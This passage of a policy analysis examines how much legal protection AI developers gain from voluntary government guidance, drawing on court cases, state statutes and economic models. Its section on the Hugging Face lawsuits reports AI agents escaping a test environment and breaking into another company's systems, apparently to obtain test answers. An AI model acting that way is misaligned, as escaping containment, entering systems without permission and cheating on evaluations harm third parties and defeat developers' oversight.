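The rule of fair notice is more useful because it doesn't depend on a promise. In 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published guidance suggesting that it cared most about indecent material that a programme repeated or dwelt on. In 2004 it decided that a single expletive could break the law. It then applied the stricter policy to award shows that Fox had already broadcast and to about seven seconds of nudity in a 2003 episode of *NYPD Blue*, for which ABC and its affiliates faced fines of about $1.24 million. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set these decisions aside because the broadcasters could not have known about the new policy when the programmes aired. The FCC could still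 apply it to later broadcasts. A developer fined for doing what an agency's guidance had allowed would have a good argument under *Fox*, but only for what it did before the agency changed its policy.

Fair notice is a weaker defense against a claim for compensation. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), two drug company sales representatives sued for unpaid overtime. The Labor Department had not objected to the industry's pay practices for decades, but then it began to support such workers in court briefs. The Supreme Court refused to defer to the department's new view because that would expose companies to "potentially massive liability" for what they had done before they heard of it. Without that deference, the justices still had to interpret the law themselves, and SmithKline won because five of the nine agreed with its reading. If one of the five had disagreed, the company might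 have had to pay despite the department's decades of silence.

### When an agency changes its mind

An agency that abandons a policy may also have to consider the people who relied on it. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security announced in a memo that it would generally not deport certain people who had come to the United States as children. The memo included a disclaimer that it conferred no substantive rights. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the department moved to end the programme in 2017, and its lawyers argued that nobody could claim to have relied on a document with such a disclaimer. In *DHS v. Regents* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five to four that the disclaimer might weaken the case for reliance, but that the department had to consider that reliance before deciding. The department could then try again with better reasons.

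A developer could make the same argument if the Commerce Department dropped a testing policy that the developer had spent heavily to follow. At best, the developer would win a delay and a fuller explanation. It couldn't use the argument against a President who revokes an executive order, because the APA, which creates the duty, doesn't cover Presidents.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) is closer to an AI company's situation, because the companies involved said they had built their applications around non-binding guidance. A 2009 statute requires makers of new tobacco products to get authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. The FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, but let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers prepared applications. Before the application deadline,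 it told applicants in guidance that it did not expect them to need long-term studies. Companies that sold flavoured nicotine liquids applied without such studies.

The FDA rejected the applications. It wanted solid evidence, such as a randomised trial or a study that followed users over time, that sweet flavours helped adult smokers quit more than tobacco flavour did. In its view, only such a benefit could outweigh the flavours' appeal to children. The applicants complained, in Justice Samuel Alito's summary as quoted by Reason, that the FDA had said in guidance "that it would do one thing and then turned around and did something different". The full Fifth Circuit agreed and called the FDA's conduct a "surprise switcheroo", according to the National Law Review.

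The Supreme Court unanimously threw out that decision. Justice Alito, writing for the Court, first asked whether the FDA had changed its position. If it had, it had to show that it knew it was changing position, give good reasons and consider any serious reliance on the old one. Most of the applicants' claims failed at the first step. The FDA had said that long-term studies might be unnecessary, but it had never said what evidence would be enough, and it had encouraged applicants to compare their products with others.

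The applicants also relied on guidance from January 2020, in which the FDA planned to act first against flavoured cartridges, which were popular with teenagers. The applicants sold bottled liquids for refillable devices, so they inferred that their products were at less risk. But the FDA was describing which illegal products it would pursue first, not which products it would authorise. Alito wrote that expecting an agency to use its enforcement discretion in a certain way does not create a "serious reliance interest", according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

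The applicants did better on one point. The FDA had told them that their plans for keeping products away from children were critical, then decided the applications without reading those plans. The justices did not decide whether this mistake mattered. They thought the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test for harmless errors, and they sent the case back for it to apply the right one, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion* (2025).

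The National Law Review blames the Fifth Circuit for reading "ambiguous and caveat-filled guidance" as a definite position. That is fair, but agencies have good reason to write guidance this way. Caveats help persuade a court that a document isn't a disguised rule, and after *Wages* they also make it hard to show that the agency has changed its position. Alito's remark about enforcement discretion is worse for AI companies, because much interim guidance consists of officials explaining how they intend to use their discretion. A company can plan around such statements, but it can't expect a US court to treat its reliance on them as a serious reason for the agency to stick to what it said.

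### Claimants who never agreed to the guidance

A company cannot use estoppel against a private claimant, because the claimant has made no statement to go back on. The company needs the court to accept the agency's reading of the law, and *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) makes that harder to count on. McKesson, a healthcare company, sent unsolicited advertisements by fax in 2009 and 2010. A clinic sued on behalf of itself and other recipients under a statute that allows them $500 for each illegal fax. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the statute did not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge treated this ruling as binding and dismissed much of the case.

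The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. A trial judge must interpret the statute independently, giving the agency's view only appropriate respect. McKesson had not relied on the FCC's ruling, which came about a decade after the faxes. But a company that relied on it today would have no more protection than McKesson, even though the ruling was a formal order, which ought to count for more than guidance.

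Many claims against AI developers will be for negligence, where no agency interprets the law and the question is whether the company took reasonable care. Following common industry practice does not settle that question. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device. Even compliance with a binding safety regulation usually counts only as evidence of care, since a reasonable company might have done more.

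In most American states, breaking a binding safety rule can be enough by itself to establish negligence. Voluntary guidance is only evidence, and either side can use it, but in practice it hurts a company that ignored it more than it helps one that followed it. A developer that followed the guidance still has to go through a trial and explain why it didn't do more. If it skipped a test that the government recommended, the claimant can easily explain that failure to a jury, and the developer may prefer to settle. Evidence of compliance also becomes outdated quickly in this field. A company that relied in 2026 on a list of good practices from 2023 would have to explain why it had ignored what had been learned since.

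### Statutes that protect good-faith reliance

Legislatures can move the loss by statute. Congress did so in the Portal-to-Portal Act of 1947, after a Supreme Court decision had exposed employers to many claims for back pay. Under 29 U.S.C. 259, an employer has a complete defence to a federal minimum wage or overtime claim if it acted in good faith, relying on and conforming to a written interpretation by the head of the Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division. The defence survives even if the department later withdraws the interpretation or a court finds it wrong. But the employer must prove that it met each condition, and a letter from a junior official does not count.

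The Truth in Lending Act, which governs what lenders must tell borrowers, contains a similar defence in 15 U.S.C. 1640(f). It protects lenders who in good faith follow a rule or interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), or an approval by an official whom it has authorised to give one. Compliance departments therefore pay close attention to the Bureau's official commentary, because it can give lenders a legal defence that a press release or speech cannot.

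These provisions do what people often expect ordinary guidance to do, but they can leave third parties with the loss. If the Labor Department wrongly tells employers that they needn't pay for certain hours, employees who worked those hours lose the money, because neither the employer nor the government has to pay them. That may be tolerable when the loss is a few hours' wages and the agency has decades of experience. It would be harder to defend for frontier AI, where the damage could be very large and CAISI's knowledge of how to prevent it is still limited. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting companies from penalties while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

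### Legitimate expectations in Europe

EU and British courts are more willing than American courts to hold an authority to its published policy, under the principle of legitimate expectations. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel challenged their fines. The European Commission had calculated the fines under guidelines published in 1998, after most of the conduct, and the companies said they had expected the lower fines of earlier years. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because businesses must expect the Commission to raise fines when competition policy requires it. But it also held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines. If the Commission departs from them without good reason, it risks breaching the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectations.

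An AI provider could use that second holding if the Commission fined it for conduct that the Commission's 2025 guidelines clearly allowed. Guidance from anyone else would help much less. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight companies had fixed prices after their lawyers advised that the arrangement was legal, and an Austrian court had approved it under national law. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the national decision excused them from a fine under EU competition law. By analogy, a provider that followed a national ministry's view of the AI Act would have little protection from the Commission.

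In the leading British case, *Coughlan* (1999), a local health authority promised a small group of patients that they could live in a new National Health Service home for as long as they chose. Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, moved there with the others. Five years later the authority decided to close the home. The Court of Appeal held that breaking the promise would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power, and that the authority had no public interest strong enough to justify it. American courts rarely give this kind of protection, because it stops a public body from changing its policy instead of only requiring it to explain the change.

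The promise has to be clear, though, and general guidance rarely is. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers who thought they had become non-resident relied on a tax authority booklet that explained how to do so. The UK Supreme Court accepted that the authority would have to honour clear guidance, but found by four to one that the booklet did not contain the promise the taxpayers claimed. A developer that relied on the government's 2023 catalogue of AI safety practices would have an even weaker case, because the government had told readers to take their own legal advice. An expectation created by a public authority also does not defeat an injured third party's claim in either Britain or the EU.

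### When a company's own promise is the problem

Guidance often calls for companies to make public commitments, and these can create liability where none existed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive business practices. Under the usual test, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and it matters to their decisions. This test itself began as guidance, in a 1983 FTC policy statement. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

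The FTC has used its power to act against deceptive practices to enforce voluntary schemes before. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies could promise to follow certain privacy principles when they received personal data from Europe. No US law made them join. But if a company claimed to take part when it didn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, and it brought dozens of such cases.

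Enforcement is slow because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It gets an order against the company and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over a 2012 privacy order. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act. A company can also protect itself by promising very little, since "we aim to test our models thoroughly" is harder to disprove than a factual claim such as "we test every model for hacking ability before release."

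On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Company leaders had signed the Joint Commitment at the White House the day before, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. In it, the companies promised, among other things, to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Duball pointed out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse. The FTC had begun its inquiry in the summer, so it wasn't enforcing the new promises, but nothing in the Joint Commitment prevents it from doing so later.

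### The Hugging Face lawsuits

The first court cases over a rogue AI system show that voluntary guidance has little to do with a developer's liability. In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the test answers. On 29 September a non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST sued over its own injury, although Duball calls the case a class action, and it is not seeking damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter computer systems without authorisation.

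Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the three California laws that LASST's legal theory combines. The state's computer crime statute forbids accessing a system "knowingly and without permission", or causing such access. The Unfair Competition Law allows lawsuits over illegal business practices. Since 1 January 2026, Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

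OpenAI has at least two serious replies. The first is that LASST must show that it lost money or property itself. LASST relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing officials and the public about the attack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so this one has some chance, but time spent preparing a lawsuit doesn't count. The second is that LASST must prove OpenAI acted "knowingly", since section 1714.46 removes one excuse but leaves the claimant to prove everything else. LASST's best evidence of knowledge is the timing. It alleges that OpenAI took a compromised server offline on 5 July, after agents had used it to reach the internet, and resumed the tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face began on 10 July.

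Much of LASST's account comes from a technical report that OpenAI published in August and from a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Guidance commonly encourages this kind of openness. No statute prevented LASST from quoting OpenAI's report against it, and lawyers at other companies have probably noticed.

Federal guidance probably could not have given OpenAI a defence, because only Hugging Face could give permission to enter its systems. California courts recognise an exception to the Unfair Competition Law for conduct that the legislature has expressly permitted, but a voluntary federal guideline is unlikely to qualify.

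California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed a larger case on 16 November. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its testing and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights the whole community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, plus any profits from the alleged violations.

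The deception claim uses OpenAI's statements about safety as evidence against it. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes Bonta's allegation that OpenAI had in truth developed "dangerous models that fail to follow instructions". The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. That may be true, but it is a weak answer to a charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests. The gap between 27 and 80 would matter less if OpenAI could show that the two figures are counts of different things.

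Bonta had also made OpenAI accept some binding promises before the attack. The agreement he signed with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025 required security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Florida is pursuing a similar theory about consumer safety. In a lawsuit filed in June, its Attorney General accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users" that ChatGPT was safe, and the state wants a court to stop the company from repeating the claim, according to the privacy group EPIC.

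### State laws that borrow federal guidance

By contrast, a few states have offered legal benefits to companies that follow voluntary federal documents, usually the AI Risk Management Framework. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, published the framework in 2023. It sets out a general method for finding, measuring and reducing risks.

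Texas adopted this approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is of little benefit to a frontier developer because the Act mainly forbids intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage self-harm, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The defence does not apply in negligence cases. It also refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST document, so federal officials can change the Texas defence by issuing a revision that Texas legislators have not reviewed.

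A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if its written cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Voluntary guidance protects companies against private claimants here because the legislature gave it that legal effect.

Colorado's experience shows the risk of planning around such promises too early. Its 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by systems that help make important decisions, such as hiring or lending. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it also followed the NIST framework. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the Act with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027, so companies that had prepared for the original defence never got to use it.

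California's S.B. 53 requires frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Office may adopt a regulation naming a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and California will treat the developer as complying with the reporting duty as long as it meets the federal standards. A developer that fails to meet them violates California law and can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Voluntary federal guidance could thus become binding on a developer that chose to follow it, and a state official could enforce it.

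This option covers incident reporting only. Other parts of S.B. 53 require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about how they are carrying it out. These requirements make some voluntary promises enforceable without proof that consumers were misled. California is still working out details such as how much a framework must contain (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*), and New York and Illinois have taken up similar approaches.

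### Guidance that disappears

How long a company can rely on guidance depends partly on who wins elections. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, published advice on how employers could check whether hiring software rejected too many applicants from one group. It also warned that employers could be liable for software that another company had designed. In January 2025, within days of President Trump's inauguration, the agency removed its AI guidance from its website. The underlying statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, did not change, so rejected applicants could still sue, but employers could no longer find the agency's explanation of how to avoid liability on its website.

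The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on a single day in May 2025, some of them more than a decade old. One was a 2024 circular saying that the law on credit reports could cover algorithmic scores of workers that employers buy from outside firms. The Bureau said it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and to reduce the burden on business. But withdrawing an interpretation doesn't repeal the law, and a later director can revive the interpretation.

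Companies that had followed these documents had quite different legal protection. A lender that had relied on an official interpretation of the Truth in Lending Act kept its defence for anything it did before the withdrawal, because Congress had written that protection into the Act. Title VII has a similar defence for employers who rely on a "written interpretation or opinion" of the EEOC, but the agency's regulations limit this to a formal opinion letter or a document that the Commission has specifically designated for the purpose. The 2023 advice on hiring software was technical assistance approved by the agency's chair, so an employer who followed it fully probably had no defence even while it was still on the website.

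## Economic models and laboratory experiments on rules without penalties

A company that follows guidance usually bears the loss if the guidance fails, and a well-advised company knows this before it decides how much to spend on safety. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled that decision as a trade-off between the cost of taking care and the chance of having to pay for harm. Guidance carries no penalty of its own, so in these models it can change a company's behaviour only by changing what the company expects a court or legislature to do. Laboratory experiments test whether people also respond to a rule for other reasons, such as what they expect from one another.

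### Why vague law can cause too much care

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper from the Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau, Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed that vague law can make companies too careful as well as careless.

In their model, a single number, x, measures how much risk a company takes. For example, a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields raises x if it runs more trains or spends less on catching sparks. The railway gains B(x) and its neighbours can expect to lose L(x). The best level for society, x\*, is the point where a little more risk would bring the railway as much extra profit as it would cost the neighbours. If everybody knew that courts would set the legal limit at x\*, the railway would stop there, because it would have to pay for the fires if it went over the limit and would give up profit without reducing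 its liability if it stayed below.

Now suppose that the railway cannot tell where a court will set the limit. Let F(x) be the probability that a court finds risk level x unlawful, and suppose that a liable railway pays for all the harm. Its expected profit is

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

If the railway starts at x\* and takes slightly more risk, its profit changes at the rate

[1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*)

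where L′ is the extra harm and F′ the extra chance of liability. The first term pushes the railway towards carelessness, because it may escape liability and so doesn't expect to pay for all the extra harm. The second term pushes it towards caution, because each improvement in care makes it less likely to pay anything at all. The railway takes too much risk if the first term is larger and too little if the second is.

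How much care a company takes therefore depends heavily on how uncertain it is about the legal standard. A company with a fairly good idea of the standard can sharply cut its chance of liability with a little more care, so it adds a safety margin, while a company with almost no idea gains little from the same effort. Guidance that narrows the range of likely standards could turn a careless company into a slightly overcautious one, which a government worried about a dangerous technology might welcome.

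Calfee and Craswell found that companies will probably be too careful even when courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient, unless the right level of risk is very close to zero. That exception may well cover the worst dangers from frontier AI, such as a model that helps somebody make a weapon. In the simplest version of Calfee and Craswell's model, where x is the probability of an accident that does a fixed amount of damage, the size of the damage doesn't affect whether the company is too careful, because it multiplies both terms of the comparison and cancels out. The model also assumes that the company can pay whatever the court awards. A developer that would go bankrupt before paying in full has less reason to worry about the largest accidents.

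An authority that issues guidance can't change the damages, but it can move the official standard. In the model, a stricter standard normally makes companies more careful, though by less than the change in the standard. But if a company already takes more risk than the standard allows, tightening the standard can leave it so far from compliance that a small improvement hardly reduces its chance of liability, and it may then take less care than before. Guidance based on the best laboratory's practices could therefore lead the worst laboratory to take less care.

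Uncertainty also harms the company, however it responds. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a company already near its best level of care gains little by adjusting, while a greater chance of the regulator's disapproval harms it directly. They think this is why large companies lobby for clarity and will accept less favourable rules to get it. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), they tie the result to "targeted" enforcement, in which a company that strays further from the law is more likely to face action. An enforcer with few staff has good reason to target companies this way.

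So when AI companies ask for certainty, they probably do value it, but that doesn't make it good for everyone else. A clear rule can provide certainty while demanding little care. Muchmore (2016), in *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, warns that arguments for legal certainty rarely affect everyone equally and often conceal a dispute over who should gain.

### Who works out what the law requires

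In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asked when someone should work out how much care is enough. Officials decide the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, before anyone acts, whereas a court decides the content of a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, when it judges what the driver did. Kaplow treated this timing separately from the amount of detail. A long document can still leave the important decisions to a court, and a rule can be a single number.

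Officials have to do more work to write a rule than a standard, because they must do the research first. Standards take more work to use, because every company has to predict what a court will decide and every court has to investigate afresh. A rule is therefore worth the research when the same situation comes up often, as it does when a rule covers millions of drivers.

Detailed rules are harder to justify for frontier AI because it has only a handful of developers and research on how to test a model can be out of date within a year. But standards get their content from court cases, and the first cases over a rogue AI system arrived only in 2026, so developers may wait a long time for judges to explain "reasonable care".

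Guidance falls between a rule and a standard. Officials do the research in advance, as they would for a rule, but a court can still decide for itself afterwards, as it would under a standard. If judges mostly agree with the officials, everyone saves money. If they don't, the public has paid for the research and each developer still has to pay lawyers to predict how a court will rule.

### An invented example

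The following figures are invented and are in millions of dollars. A developer is about to release a model and will owe 200 if a court holds it liable for harm. The developer can choose from three levels of care.

With no guidance, low care costs 5 and carries a 30 percent risk of a liability of 200, so the expected liability is 60 and the total is 65. Middle care costs 20 and carries a 10 percent risk, for a total of 40. High care costs 45 and carries a 2 percent risk, for a total of 49.

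| Level of care | No guidance | Guidance endorses middle care | Safe harbour for middle care | Guidance, with a possible later statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 65 | 95 | 95 | at least 110 |
| Middle | 40 | 36 | 20 | 51 |
| High | 49 | 49 | 49 | 49 |

Before the government has published anything, a developer that only wants to minimise its expected costs chooses middle care, because ordinary liability law already gives it a reason to be fairly careful. But it lacks protection, since half of its expected cost of 40 is liability.

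The government then publishes guidance that endorses middle care. The risk at that level falls to 8 percent, because a developer can show a court that it followed official advice. The risk at low care rises to 45 percent, because a claimant can show that the developer ignored the guidance. The cost of middle care falls by 4 and the cost of low care rises by 30, so the guidance works much more as a threat than as a reward, as voluntary guidance tends to in negligence cases.

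This developer doesn't change its behaviour, however. The guidance matters to a developer that had underestimated the risk of liability from low care. Before the guidance, low care was the cheapest choice for any developer that put that risk below 17.5 percent. A hurried or optimistic company might easily have believed the risk was that low, and the guidance gives its lawyers a strong argument against that belief.

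A true safe harbour would remove the remaining liability, so middle care would cost the developer 20 instead of 36. The difference of 16 is the expected liability that guidance leaves with the developer. Under a safe harbour, people who would have won in court would bear that 16 instead, unless the government compensated them. The developer would also lose most of its reason to take high care, which would cost 29 more than middle care instead of 13 more.

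Finally, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a later statute will require more than the guidance did. A developer at middle care would then have to refit its systems at a cost of 30, while one at high care would already comply. The expected refit adds 15 to the cost of middle care, raising it from 36 to 51, and at least as much to the cost of low care. High care becomes the cheapest choice, so a careful developer does more than the guidance recommends.

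The margin is only 2, but the possible gains and losses are larger. A developer that followed the guidance pays 36 if the statute never comes, 13 less than its cautious rival, and 66 if it does, 17 more than the rival. The government has in effect invited the developer to bet that no statute will come, and one that took the guidance as settled would not have known this. High care becomes the better choice once the chance of a statute exceeds about 43 percent.

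The government could remove most of this risk without promising anyone immunity. If it let companies that followed the guidance keep their existing systems, or paid for the refit itself, middle care would again cost 36. A safe harbour would also keep middle care cheapest, at 35 including the refit, but at the victims' expense.

The example makes guidance look better than it is in one respect, because it assumes the developer knows all the probabilities. In practice, the developer would have to guess the chance of a statute and revise that guess with every election. Muchmore argues that a steady, moderate level of legal uncertainty is probably better than large swings between certainty and confusion. On that view, Biden's short-lived Executive Order 14110 may have been worse for planning than a vaguer policy that lasted.

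### Promises made to avoid a statute

In the example, a possible statute raises the cost of following guidance, but economists who study pollution have usually treated the threat of a statute as the reason companies take any voluntary action.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a bargain between a regulator and a polluter when a statute may follow if they fail to agree. If a statute would cost a company 100 and has a 30 percent chance of passing, the company should accept any voluntary deal that costs it less than 30. At 80 percent, it should accept almost any deal that costs less than 80. With a single company, Segerson and Miceli found that there is always some deal both sides prefer to waiting, because voluntary measures can be more flexible and cheaper to run. A more probable statute generally produces a stricter deal, which may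 reach the best level for society if the probability is high enough.

When several companies are involved, each would prefer that the others make the sacrifice, because a company that does nothing also escapes the statute if the others' efforts persuade the legislature to hold back. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can prevent a deal altogether. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that faces a tax unless it meets a joint target. They found that free-riding need not prevent a deal, since a sub-group of companies still has a reason to take part even while the others benefit for free.

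Judging by these models, the US federal government is in a poor position to get costly promises. Trump opposes a federal statute, so companies have little reason to concede much to avoid one, and a Joint Commitment with no announced means of enforcement is roughly what one would expect. The European Commission could make a more credible threat while companies were deciding whether to sign its code, because the AI Act allowed it to impose common rules if the code proved inadequate. Meta's refusal to sign isn't a clear case of free-riding, since the Act's duties apply to Meta anyway.

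Companies may also act early to stop the public from asking for a statute. In the model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), consumers must spend money and effort to organise before they can win regulation. Suppose that a statute would be worth 10 to them and organising would cost 4. If the industry voluntarily gives them slightly more than 6, the statute would add less than 4, so they don't organise. They are no worse off than if they had organised and won, and the industry avoids the stricter rule. The article also reports that American companies cut their toxic releases more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was greater. The measure is rough, because people who join such groups may also put pressure on companies in other ways.

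The public in this model knows exactly what a promise is worth, but real people may settle for less. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, in the *American Political Science Review*, reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. This evidence is closer to AI policy than most laboratory work because some participants were the kind of people who ask for regulation or write it. However, the experiments measured demand for rules, and a legislature may pass or drop a bill for many other reasons.

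Together, these results point to a weakness in voluntary commitments. The threat of a statute leads a company to make a promise, but if the promise stops the bill, the company loses that reason to keep it. Glachant (2004) modeled part of this problem by assuming that the agreement is not legally binding and that polluters can lobby Congress. In his model, a voluntary agreement never reaches the best result for society, but it can still be better than the statute Congress would actually pass, because lobbyists influence the statute as well.

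Glachant's comparison is useful because critics often measure voluntary commitments against an ideal law that nobody has proposed, when the actual alternative may sometimes be nothing. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers schemes in which the government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity. He suggests that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has blocked stronger ones. The White House and CAISI can offer AI companies roughly the same things. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, finds that an agreement can raise companies' costs and leave society worse off.

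### Tim Wu's defence of threats

Agencies, like legislatures, can make threats. In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended agencies that use informal warnings in place of formal rules, a practice that most legal writers treat as an abuse. Wu, a law professor at Columbia, limited his defence to rapidly changing industries, where the facts are unclear and still developing. He thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

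Wu considers the choices open to an agency facing a new technology. It can make a rule, but the rule will probably last a long time and rest on poor information, and lawsuits over it will create years of uncertainty. It can do nothing, but then the industry will form its habits without public influence. Or it can issue a threat, which is quicker than making a rule and easier to withdraw. Wu thought that companies might also prefer threats, and that they had some protection because an agency whose threat fails must turn to formal action.

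One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, who told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the right to use any application. No rule required them to. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. The company settled within a month and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

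Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, saw the same events as a warning. In his view the FCC had enforced one man's speech, and courts later found that the agency lacked the authority to regulate in this way. He also thought Wu had left out an obvious third choice, which is for an agency that lacks facts to gather them through public inquiries, workshops and staff investigations before telling anyone what to do.

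Wu wants agencies to use threats because they know too little to write good rules. Brito's most telling objection is that an agency that knows too little will also make bad threats. These are pointless if companies ignore them and do real harm if companies obey. Wu can answer that a bad threat is easier to correct than a bad regulation. That seems right when the agency admits its error, but officials have reputations to protect, and Brito points out that Wu offers no evidence that they usually back down.

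Brito's main example is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets and launched in 2009. Some children swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. The company added warnings and stopped selling through about 600 shops that did not meet its conditions for keeping the toy away from children. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked the makers of such toys to stop selling them, and eleven agreed. When the company behind Buckyballs did not, the agency's staff contacted stores that sold the toy, and several large ones stopped selling it. The company closed that December, before any judge had decided whether the product was unlawful.

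Brito calls this one anecdote, and much of his account comes from the company's founder. The agency also went beyond threats, filing a legal complaint in July and proposing a rule in September. Still, the case exposes a gap in Wu's argument, because the company was willing to refuse and go to court but its retailers had no reason to take the risk. Frontier developers depend on cloud providers and business customers, who might be just as unwilling to defend somebody else's product against the government.

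Another reply to Wu is that threats can become outdated. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) studied how the FDA dealt with computerised medical devices. The agency began with the kind of informal approach Wu recommends and kept it for about twenty-five years, while computers changed completely. Cortez argues that a tentative policy becomes a weak default, which often lasts until a disaster revives interest in regulation. He prefers the FCC's handling of the internet because the agency followed its early threats with binding rules. Agencies that fear acting too soon could also experiment with the timing of rules.

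Cortez and Brito thus draw opposite lessons from the FCC. Cortez's advice to use threats as a short first step works only if the agency has the power to follow them with rules. In January 2014, an appeals court struck down the central parts of the FCC's 2010 internet rules because the agency had exceeded its powers. CAISI has no power to make rules, so without an act of Congress its guidance can only become outdated or be revised.

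It is also unclear how much AI guidance Wu was defending. He excluded "mere policy guidelines, studies, reports", because a threat must give some warning of action to come. By that definition, CAISI's testing guidelines don't count as threats, but a private call from an official who controls export licences would. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, rejects the exclusion, because even a report can form part of a pattern of pressure when its author has power over the reader. He accepts that such pressure can be useful and is a normal part of making policy. His main concern is secrecy, since courts can decide whether persuasion has become coercion only when somebody sues, and companies that want to stay on good terms with officials seldom do. He proposes more openness about contacts between officials and companies, which would be harder to arrange for the June 2026 order because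 its tests for covered models are classified.

### Rules without deterrents in the laboratory

All these models assume that companies respond only to expected costs. Economists have tested whether people behave this way with an experiment called a public goods game. In a three-player version, each player receives 20 points and can keep them or put them in a common pot. Each point in the pot gives every player half a point. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 30 points. But a player who contributes 20 points gets only 10 back, so a selfish player keeps all 20 and hopes the others are more generous.

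If a rule tells everyone to contribute and fines those who don't 14 points, even a selfish player does best by contributing. If the fine is only 4 points, a player who keeps the money still comes out 6 points ahead. Most of the interesting questions about guidance concern the second kind of rule, which a purely selfish player would break.

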